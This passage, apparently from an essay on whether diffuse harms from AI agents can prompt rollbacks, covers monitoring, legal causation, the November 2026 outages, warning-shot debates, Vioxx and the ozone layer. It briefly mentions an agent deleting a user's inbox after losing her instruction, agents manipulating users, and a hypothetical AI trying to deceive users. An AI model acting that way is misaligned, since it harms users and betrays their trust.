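| 3 | 1 month | 4 days |
| 5 | 10 months | 8 days |
| 7 | 6 years | 12 days |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 triples the delay but makes false alarms nearly 70 times rarer. False alarms add up when a provider watches many measures. With 300 separate measures and a threshold of 5, it would get about one a day even if nothing was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues warn that staff have to check and sort such alerts, and that this burden may grow as AI systems do. The delays in the table are counted from when outcomes reach the provider. If missed payments take three months to appear in its data, detection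 takes three months and eight days.

Monitoring also works only for outcomes that someone thought to measure. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in cloud services for generative AI, even though engineers already monitor these services closely.

### A real harm with no provable victim

A clear rise in missed payments does not show which users missed a payment because of the money agent. Lawyers distinguish general causation, meaning that a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm to a particular person. A randomised trial could establish general causation for the agent, but a user who missed a payment would still have to show that the agent was responsible and not, for example, a lost job.

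When there is no better evidence about the individual, experts sometimes use the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among people exposed to the product divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who were not. The probability that the product caused a given case is then:

(RR − 1)/RR

The money agent's relative risk is 1.1, so of every 1,100 users who miss a payment, about 1,000 would have missed one anyway. The agent accounts for the other 100, so the probability that it caused any one user's missed payment is 100/1,100, or about 9%. This probability reaches 50% only when a product doubles the risk.

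That figure matters because civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US appeals court in 1995 required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it more than doubled the risk. About 1.1 million of the money agent's 100 million users miss a payment, and each can show only a 9% probability that the agent was responsible. A court applying the same standard could reject every claim, even though the agent had harmed 100,000 of the claimants.

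A regulator deciding on a rollback does not face this obstacle, because it needs to know only that the product does harm, not whom it harmed. For instance, the trial that led to the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx found that the drug slightly less than doubled cardiovascular risk. But if claims for damages fail, the company loses one of its main financial reasons to act before a regulator forces it to.

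The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argued that the formula can understate the probability of causation because it counts only additional cases and overlooks cases that the product brought forward. If the agent makes people miss a payment in June who would otherwise have missed one in December, the yearly total does not change. The formula then gives a probability of zero, although the agent harmed all of them.

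The average can also hide large differences between users. A relative risk of 1.1 could mean that 95% of users face no extra risk and 5% face three times the normal risk. For that 5%, the probability of causation would be 67%, enough to win in court if they could prove they belonged to the group. An agent that prevents missed payments for some users and causes them for others could harm many people and still have a relative risk of 1.

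Another objection is that, under the 50% cut-off, a company whose product raises a risk by 90% might pay nothing, while one whose product raises it by 110% might have to compensate everyone who fell ill, including the many who would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal scholars prefer proportional liability, under which the money agent's provider would pay each claimant 9% of their loss. The provider's total payments would then match the harm it did, but many of them would go to people it never harmed.

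### What agent logs can and cannot prove

Good records can sometimes make these probabilities unnecessary. If a log shows that an agent sent a payment to the wrong account, the customer does not need a relative risk to prove that the agent sent it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving how users interacted with a system, what its agents did, and any changes to their tasks or permissions. They also recommend that organisations record design changes, safeguards and approvals, so investigators can tell whether a management decision contributed. In Summer Yue's case, such a log could confirm whether the agent lost her instruction before it started working on her inbox.

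Logs are much more useful for tracing an agent's own actions than for tracing manipulation, where the harm depends on how a person reacted. A record of the money agent's advice to take out a loan would prove that it gave the advice, but not that the customer would otherwise have refused the loan. Showing that would still require comparing the customer with people who received different advice. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even from records that a company has tried to anonymise.

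The evidence may also be scattered across several firms. A travel company's booking agent might combine one firm's model with another's cloud service and a third's payment software. If it books the wrong flight, the travel company may have the customer's request but not the data showing how the model interpreted it. Sidhu and colleagues say that no single organisation can see every sign of harm in such a chain. Each firm also has a reason to suspect that the fault lies in another firm's part of the chain.

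*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found that being able to identify who was responsible did not reliably bring greater accountability. Many incidents involving big technology companies drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown creators produced some of the strongest demands for new laws. These patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general, because the database relies on media reports and its editors only began tagging responses in 2023.

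### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Millions of people could see that something was wrong. Some press reports blamed AI, even "rogue AI", but the organisations gave other explanations.

The ground stop on 13 November has the most detailed public account. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that communications became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (MPR News, 2026) reports that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began with a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to Bedford,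 a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fibre-optic line was stopping the router from configuring itself properly. A flood of messages then spread through the network over a backup copper line.

Bedford was describing a preliminary analysis that the agency was still evaluating, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris, which employs the technician and maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer to change its software. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had said it believed the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused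 nationwide ground stop*. Officials said at least 68 earlier installations of the same devices had gone smoothly.

The companies disagreed about the cause even though they could point to one device and the day it was installed. An AI agent built from several companies' products could lead to the same argument with less physical evidence. But the FAA did not need to determine the cause before taking precautions. FedScoop reports that the agency disabled a potentially faulty function on about 60 routers after the ground stop.

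The other organisations blamed ordinary technical faults:

- Microsoft said a bug introduced in July had left more than 80% of its Microsoft 365 gateway servers unresponsive, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. The company said AI agents were not involved.
- JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug in its own hardware systems and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* reports. Other banks' customers had trouble with payments to or from Chase.
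- The NSA attributed the failure of its classified network to routine maintenance, and Apple blamed an internal update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

Little evidence supported the suspicion that AI was directly responsible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He was relying on a technology-industry contact he would not name, and in the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Fortune nevertheless published the story under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under attack from rogue AI".

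People also suspected SMART, an AI system that the FAA was introducing to help predict air traffic problems. It raised questions because its national rollout came shortly before the failure. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and the system's developer denied any connection with the ground stop. SMART makes recommendations to people and does not control flights.

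These denials are not conclusive. Marcus Rogers, a digital forensics researcher at Purdue University, told the Los Angeles Times that companies may withhold information because they fear shareholder lawsuits. He also asked how a company that did not yet know the cause could rule out a cyberattack. But these doubts are not evidence that a rogue agent caused any of the outages, and the public accounts contain no such evidence.

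The case that AI contributed indirectly is stronger. AI models have made finding security flaws much faster, so companies are rushing to fix them before attackers exploit them. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Some experts said that emergency fixes were going into critical systems without full testing. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched fixes to the NSA failure and to the "banking outages".

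This explanation fits some of the failures better than others. The router in Arkansas was part of a routine replacement of copper wire with fibre, and Microsoft traced its outage to a four-month-old bug. JPMorgan Chase did not mention a security fix in its statement. Lichtenberg cites an FBI official who traced that outage to software the bank had released the same day, which could have been a hurried fix or any other update. Some headlines blurred the difference between AI finding flaws and AI causing failures. Tangermann (2026) is titled *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but it describes people overloading systems with updates meant to protect them from AI-assisted attacks.

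If hurried fixes did cause some of the outages, it is not obvious what to roll back. The affected organisation can remove a faulty update, but withdrawing the AI model that found the original flaw would leave that flaw open to attackers with similar tools.

The timing of the failures also made people suspect a common cause. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures by coincidence were "statistically improbable". As with the 737 MAX, however, people noticed the cluster first and estimated its odds afterwards. Those odds depend on how often large computer systems normally fail and on which failures would have counted, and nobody had established either beforehand. After the first two outages, journalists and the public were also more likely to notice the next ones.

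Officials could be right that the outages were unrelated even if AI had made all of them more likely. If hurried security fixes raised the normal rate of major outages by half, the relative risk would be 1.5, and a third of the outages would not have happened without those fixes. Counting outages could not show which ones these were. To identify them, investigators would need each organisation's records of what it had changed, why, and how much testing it had skipped.

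## Whether sudden events move institutions more than steady losses

The FAA forecast further 737 MAX crashes but did not ground the aircraft in response, so an estimate of harm is not always enough to prompt a rollback. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied why governments respond to some losses and neglect others, and many of them give sudden events a special role in their explanations.

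### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues get the US government's attention. He thought that statistics often fail to do this until something gives the problem a push, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad. His own narrower definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in *During Disaster*, covers an event that

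- is sudden and relatively rare,
- does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm,
- concentrates the harm in one area or "community of interest", and
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will have much effect.

*After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, only some of which changed the political agenda. Much depended on who was already organised around the issue, a point developed in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). Seismologists and engineers were ready to press Congress for safety programmes after an earthquake, but no comparable group was ready to do so after a hurricane. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act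 the following year. School shootings also dominate the news but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

Some research has found that a single event rarely leads to new policy and that experiencing several has more effect. The 737 MAX and Waymo rollbacks fit this pattern, but Airbus acted after an incident on a single flight.

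COVID-19 took over the agenda even though it did not fit most of Birkland's definition. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it spread over months, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before the public paid attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted quarterly mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with case numbers. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the Congressional Record and over 300% more newspaper stories.

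For bird flu, one standard deviation was about eight human cases, and it was associated with 32% more entries in the Congressional Record. The percentages for both diseases are approximate because the researchers read them directly from the coefficients of a model that normally expresses effects as logarithms. Converting them would give about 100% for COVID-19 and 37% for bird flu. Either way, the increase associated with eight cases of bird flu, which might become a pandemic, was more than a third of the increase associated with 1.7 million cases of COVID-19.

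DeLeo and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates a focusing event from a statistic. When cases rise quickly enough, people treat the whole series as one event and react to milestones such as 100,000 deaths. A slower rise can also change policy. Bird flu cases accumulated over several years, which gave US officials time to revise their emergency planning and the liability rules for vaccines.

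A diffuse harm from AI agents might therefore dominate the agenda without a disaster if someone published frequent counts and they rose within weeks or months. Doctors and laboratories already had ways to report infections, but nobody keeps a comparable count of people who got bad advice from an AI agent.

Attention to COVID-19 did not guarantee preventive laws either. Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, mostly to provide money or relax the rules of existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues found none designed to prevent a similar crisis, although they were writing while the pandemic was still under way.

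### Why an event can pass without a response

Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for attention, the policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the politics stream includes the public mood, interest groups and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a brief "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most of these windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can design a solution, so advocates may need to have one ready.

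Nuclear accidents show how much this preparation matters. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the technical and legal staff to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. Radioactive fallout had crossed borders and could be traced to one reactor. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating, but governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

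A ready solution is not enough without political support. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book that argues for halting superintelligent AI development, gives the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous. Some biosecurity experts had warned about such research before COVID-19, and a ban would have affected few laboratories. The pandemic did not lead to a global ban, even though a laboratory leak may have caused it.

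A rollback can be much easier to arrange than a treaty or a new law. The FAA already had the power to ground aircraft, and California's DMV had the power to suspend permits, so neither had to wait for a legislature. Airbus had the previous software version available. Kingdon's theory explains how issues reach a crowded political agenda, and a regulator whose whole job is to watch one industry probably needs less of a shock than the theory implies. The theory applies more directly where a legislature would first have to grant the authority to withdraw a system.

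### Many small losses against a few large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend their interests. Suppose an AI agent costs each of its 100 million users $5 a year through small mistakes, while withdrawing it would cost the provider $300 million. Together the users lose $500 million a year, which is more than the provider would lose. But a user who spends a week campaigning for withdrawal can recover only $5 a year, and would recover the same amount if somebody else did the campaigning, whereas the provider can justify spending millions on lawyers and lobbyists.

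Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, discusses the same argument applied to clean air. Each person gains a little from regulation, while a few companies bear most of the cost, so lawmakers would be expected to hear far more from the companies. Yet the United States has extensive environmental regulation, which is difficult to explain with this theory.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to explain such exceptions. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he distinguished four kinds of politics by whether people perceive a policy's costs and benefits as falling on a few or on many.

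| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Many pay** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

Leaving the harmful agent in place resembles client politics, since the provider keeps its revenue while millions of users each lose a little. Withdrawing it would be entrepreneurial politics, in which someone has to mobilise the users against the provider. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an "unexpectedly powerful force" in American politics between 1966 and 1994.

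In the mid-1960s, tens of thousands of Americans died on the roads every year, in crashes that rarely made national news. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, argued in a 1965 book that manufacturers were partly to blame for unsafe designs. Public interest grew sharply in March 1966, after General Motors admitted having him investigated, and Congress passed a vehicle safety law that September. A corporate scandal, rather than any particular crash, helped bring about a law to address these steady losses.

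Olson's argument also weakens when one organisation bears many people's losses or already represents those people. If a bank's customers all use the same agent, the bank might see the combined cost of the agent's errors in its own accounts and could cancel the contract without organising anybody. A trade union or consumer association already has staff and members, so it doesn't have to recruit them for each new problem.

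Some users may also side with the provider. If most users find the agent worth far more than the $5 it costs them, they would lose from a withdrawal too, and the dispute would move towards majoritarian politics. Their silence could then mean either that they accept the cost or that they don't know about it, and a regulator cannot tell which from the number of complaints.

### Accidents as signals, and victims with names

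The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the number of deaths in an accident poorly predicts how strongly the public reacts. Surveys showed that people judge hazards largely by how much they dread them and how unknown they seem. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Hazards seem more unknown when they are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

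People take an accident involving a dreaded or unknown hazard as a sign that worse may follow. Slovic noted that a train crash may kill many people but have little wider effect, because railways are familiar. He contrasted this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but brought enormous costs for the nuclear industry. Congress's interest in eight bird flu cases also fits his account.

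This complicates the distinction between information and shock, because a frightened public may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about a technology it does not understand, much as the DMV did about Waymo's cars. Diffuse harms from AI agents are new, hard to observe and often delayed, so by Slovic's criteria a credible finding of harm could worry people more than the size of the harm would suggest. But these harms score low on dread, and agents will seem less unknown as people get used to them.

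A separate psychological argument is that people tend to help a particular person more than people described only by statistics, which is called the identifiable-victim effect. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for one sick girl's operation but care little if underfunded hospitals cause a barely noticeable rise in preventable deaths. That rise is an example of a diffuse harm.

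In the best-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43.

Later evidence suggests that identifying a victim has a much smaller effect on helping. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 estimates and found an average correlation of 0.05 between the two, so identification explains about 0.25% of the variation in helping (0.05²). The effect was larger in some circumstances, such as when a photograph showed a single child living in poverty. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the 2007 study with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

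The failed replication is good evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it cannot rule out a very small one. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people in each group (16/0.1²), by the rule of thumb used earlier for the money agent.

These experiments also measure private donations. A regulator has legal duties and technical staff, and may have to defend its decision in court, so a single victim's story should matter less to it. A named victim may still matter to journalists and legislators, but the experimental evidence is too weak to show that institutions cannot respond to statistical harm.

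### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who fear that much more powerful AI could cause a catastrophe often discuss "warning shots", meaning events short of catastrophe that make others take the larger danger seriously. Some hope for one because they doubt that governments will act without it.

Others who want an immediate halt to building more capable AI think it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot. They propose seven criteria for a successful one: it must be likely to happen, come early enough to allow a response, be visceral and sudden, surprise people, be attributed to AI, and turn people against further AI development. They also recognise Kingdon's point that a suitable policy must be ready.

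These criteria give discouraging results when applied to particular disasters. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on fuel or water supplies would be easier to connect with AI, but people have expected such attacks for years, and companies would probably argue for more AI in cyber defence. The proponents conclude that an adequate warning shot may well never come.

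Not all of these conditions are necessary, because past events have changed policy without meeting every one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects events that activists used to argue for restrictions on other technologies, including the ozone hole, which scientists had predicted. In four other entries, the response was only loosely related to the harm.

| Event | Harm, as AI Impacts rates it | What followed |
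|---|---|---|
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | More opposition to genetically modified organisms, and in effect an EU moratorium |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules, and no new US nuclear plants begun for decades |
| Tuskegee syphilis study, exposed in 1972 | Significant, in one area | A 1974 law that led to ethics boards for research on people |
| COVID-19 as a possible laboratory leak | Significant, worldwide | No significant policy change |

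AI Impacts is more confident about some of these entries than others, and the events were not the only causes of what followed. Dolly arrived during public alarm over mad cow disease, and US companies had cancelled many planned nuclear plants before Three Mile Island. The Tuskegee case is especially relevant to slow harms because researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the sudden event was the public finding out.

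Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues that an event becomes a warning shot only for people who already have a picture of the danger. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. Hospitals would report the deaths one at a time and blame power cuts or a bad update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on. Her own warning shot was ChatGPT, which harmed nobody but convinced her that AI was progressing much faster than she had thought.

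The November 2026 outages partly support her argument. The organisations gave separate technical explanations, as in her hospital story, but many people immediately suspected AI without good evidence. People who expect AI disasters may also blame AI for failures it did not cause. Prior beliefs help people settle on a cause faster, but not necessarily more accurately, so investigators still need records and comparisons.

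A reader's comment under Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who doubts that near misses can settle disputes because a warning shot is a conclusion, "not a fact or observation". If an AI system tries to deceive its users and fails, people disagree about whether it was a danger or a minor bug that the company has fixed. When nothing bad follows, people get used to such behaviour and take further risks.

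Gwern's description fits the FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash, even though that was a disaster, not a near miss. It fits California's treatment of Waymo less well, because the DMV had the authority to act on a danger before it caused an injury. A rule about near misses settles part of the argument over what they mean before the next one occurs.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a disaster caused by today's relatively weak AI systems might lead people to address the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could argue that they needed to build better AI for defence. The page cites the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a response driven more by what some officials already wanted than by who had carried out the attacks.

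This objection matters less for rollback. To withdraw the system that did the harm, a regulator needs evidence about that system, but it doesn't need a conclusion about superintelligence or public opposition to AI in general. A warning shot can therefore lead a regulator to withdraw one product even if it doesn't persuade people to halt AI development.

Some people who also want AI development to stop reply that no disaster is needed. They point to growing concern about AI since early 2026 and suggest that job losses or other effects on society could create the political will to stop. They also argue that politicians could come to see advanced AI as a threat to their own lives, much as governments saw nuclear weapons as a danger before those weapons had destroyed any country. Critics answer that people change such beliefs because of vivid experiences and seldom because of abstract predictions,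 although a realistic fictional scenario might be vivid enough.

The example of job losses doesn't involve a crash, but it does not show that a steady loss would be enough to move institutions. If a large share of office workers lost their jobs within a few months, unemployment figures could prompt action as COVID-19 case counts did, but if companies hired slightly fewer people every year for a decade, no month's figures would stand out.

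### Which requirements diffuse harms cannot meet

Birkland's definition and the warning-shot criteria overlap enough to combine into one set of requirements. Diffuse harms fail to meet some of these by nature, and others only because nobody has measured the harm or organised the people affected.

| Requirement | Can a diffuse harm meet it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Not if the loss builds up gradually | A sudden disclosure |
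| Concentrated | Not if it affects the whole population | Finding out whether one group bears most of it |
| Visceral | Rarely, since there may be no provable victim | Examples, though they cannot prove the total |
| Known to officials and the public together | Yes, but the company may know first | Prompt publication |
| Attributed to a system | Often, but not if many systems share the cause | Comparison groups and version records |
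| Early enough to act on | Yes, if the data arrive quickly | Continuous monitoring |
| Followed by pressure | Yes, if those affected find out | Unions, consumer groups or large customers |
| Matched by a ready remedy | Yes | An earlier version and the authority to order its return |

Either a crash or a diffuse harm can be surprising, depending on what people expected. Many people already expect AI to take jobs, so even large job losses may not change their minds. Diffuse harms are more likely than crashes, since widely used agents are almost certain to make many small mistakes.

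Suddenness is the feature that diffuse harms most clearly lack, by definition, but only when the harm is spread over time. Harm spread thinly over many people can still be sudden, as when a faulty update wastes an hour for each of ten million users on the same afternoon. When a harm is gradual, a leak or a court case can serve as the sudden event. A published study might do the same, but only if somebody has measured the harm or kept the records and there is a way for the findings to become public. The FAA's forecast had no such effect in 2018 because the public did not see it for another year.

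The lack of a provable victim is harder to overcome. A journalist can interview someone who missed a debt payment after using the money agent described earlier, but the agent probably did not cause that missed payment. Campaigners would do better to use the interview to explain the problem and the trial data to prove it.

When many companies' AI agents reduce hiring in the same occupation, excellent data may not be enough to attribute the lost jobs to any one agent. Even with a strong union and a sympathetic legislature, the workers would have to make demands about the use of AI in that occupation rather than about a single product.

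## Diffuse harms outside AI that led to withdrawal or restriction

Governments and companies have sometimes acted against harms that were more gradual or more widely spread than a crash. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2024 Britain quashed hundreds of convictions that rested on a faulty accounting system, and in 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Vioxx and the ozone-damaging chemicals are no longer sold, but the accounting system is still running and most Australian teenagers are still on social media.

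### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Doctors prescribed it mainly for arthritis, and its selling point was that it damaged the stomach less than older painkillers. If an elderly patient taking it had a heart attack, the doctor had no particular reason to suspect the drug. Regulators relied heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* points out that such reports are poor at revealing a rise in a common condition. An estimated 90% or more of serious drug reactions also go unreported.

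The first strong sign of danger from rofecoxib came in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, in which Merck gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports 18 non-fatal heart attacks among the 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and four among the 4,029 on naproxen.

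VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The trial's investigators suggested the second, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent nearly four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded so few heart attacks that the true rate on rofecoxib could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 13 times the rate on naproxen. At the low end, naproxen would have needed to prevent only a third of heart attacks, which is not far from what some trials have found for aspirin, so the data could not rule out the investigators' explanation.

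Other researchers raised concerns in 2001. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis that added unpublished VIGOR data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events. That year the FDA had Merck add the findings to Vioxx's label, and the drug stayed on sale.

Merck's APPROVe trial settled the question, although it was designed to test whether rofecoxib stopped colon growths that can turn into cancer from coming back. The comparison group took a placebo, so the results could not be explained by a rival painkiller protecting the heart. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* gives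 the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92, and adds that the increase became significant only after 18 months of treatment. The journal that published APPROVe later corrected that claim because of a statistical error, so the danger may have begun sooner.

An outside safety board could examine the trial's results while patients were still taking the drug, an arrangement similar to the stop rules some researchers propose for AI. On the board's advice, Merck ended the trial about two months early. It withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after VIGOR was published.

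Vioxx is a counterexample to the literal claim that there is no rollback without a crash. Merck withdrew the drug on the basis of 72 events in a table, none of which anyone could confidently blame on it. No regulator had ordered a withdrawal, and there was no footage or famous victim. Merck did have strong reasons to act once it had the result, because continued sales would have invited lawsuits and patients could switch to other painkillers. It was sued anyway, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. It settled even though, by the formula used earlier for the money agent, a relative risk of 1.92 means a 48% chance that the drug caused a given user's heart attack, just short of "more likely than not".

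Vioxx harmed many people during the delay. The drug-safety researcher David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites the estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal. *Early Identification* gives a worldwide figure of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events, calculated by applying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to more than 80 million users. That figure is probably much too high, because many people took Vioxx for only weeks, while the trial's patients took it for years.

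### How other medicines came off the market

Most withdrawals of medicines have not depended on trials. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs that companies or authorities had withdrawn for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each drug, they recorded the best evidence available before it was first withdrawn.

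| Best evidence before withdrawal | Medicines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised studies that followed patients | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports, including some small comparative studies | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from how the drug works, or from animals | 56 | 12.1% |

In a case report, a doctor describes a patient who fell ill after taking a drug. A few such reports can be persuasive when the illness is rare and distinctive, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young adult. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, at 18% of the medicines. Deaths featured in only a quarter of the withdrawals, so, as with the aircraft and robotaxi rollbacks, a death was not necessary. But most of the withdrawals began with identifiable patients, which makes these cases closer to discrete harms than Vioxx was. A case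 report can capture an AI agent deleting someone's inbox, whereas detecting a slightly higher rate of missed debt payments would need a trial like APPROVe.

Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contains only 26 medicines.

The median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs whose side effects were reported soon after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after that first report, so better detection shortens only part of the time to withdrawal. Authorities also reached different decisions about the same drugs. They withdrew only 43 of the 462 medicines worldwide, and withdrew 179 in just one country.

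### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were rising into the upper atmosphere, breaking apart and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. The harm was so diffuse that a cancer patient could never trace the disease to a can of hairspray. Scientists also had no CFC-free atmosphere to use as a comparison.

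Some governments nevertheless acted within a few years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar measures. Scientists had not yet measured any ozone loss they could confidently attribute to CFCs, so the case for acting rested on chemistry and computer models. It helped that manufacturers could cheaply replace the gas with hydrocarbons or a pump, and that many Americans had already stopped buying the sprays.

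CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, insulation and industrial cleaning than in aerosols. Chemical companies opposed wider restrictions, and growth in these uses eventually offset much of the fall in aerosol use of CFCs.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. The station had taken measurements since the 1950s, so they could compare the new readings with earlier ones. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged the lowest as possible errors and nobody had yet published them. Coloured maps later made from the satellite data showed the loss as a hole over Antarctica. Molina and Rowland's theory had predicted a slow thinning of the ozone layer, so the size and location of the hole surprised even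 scientists who accepted the theory.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Investigators had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were still flying through it that month, and the measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing. The United Nations Environment Programme had been hosting talks on ozone for years, and governments had signed a framework treaty in March 1985, before the public knew about the hole. Its discovery added urgency to the negotiations.

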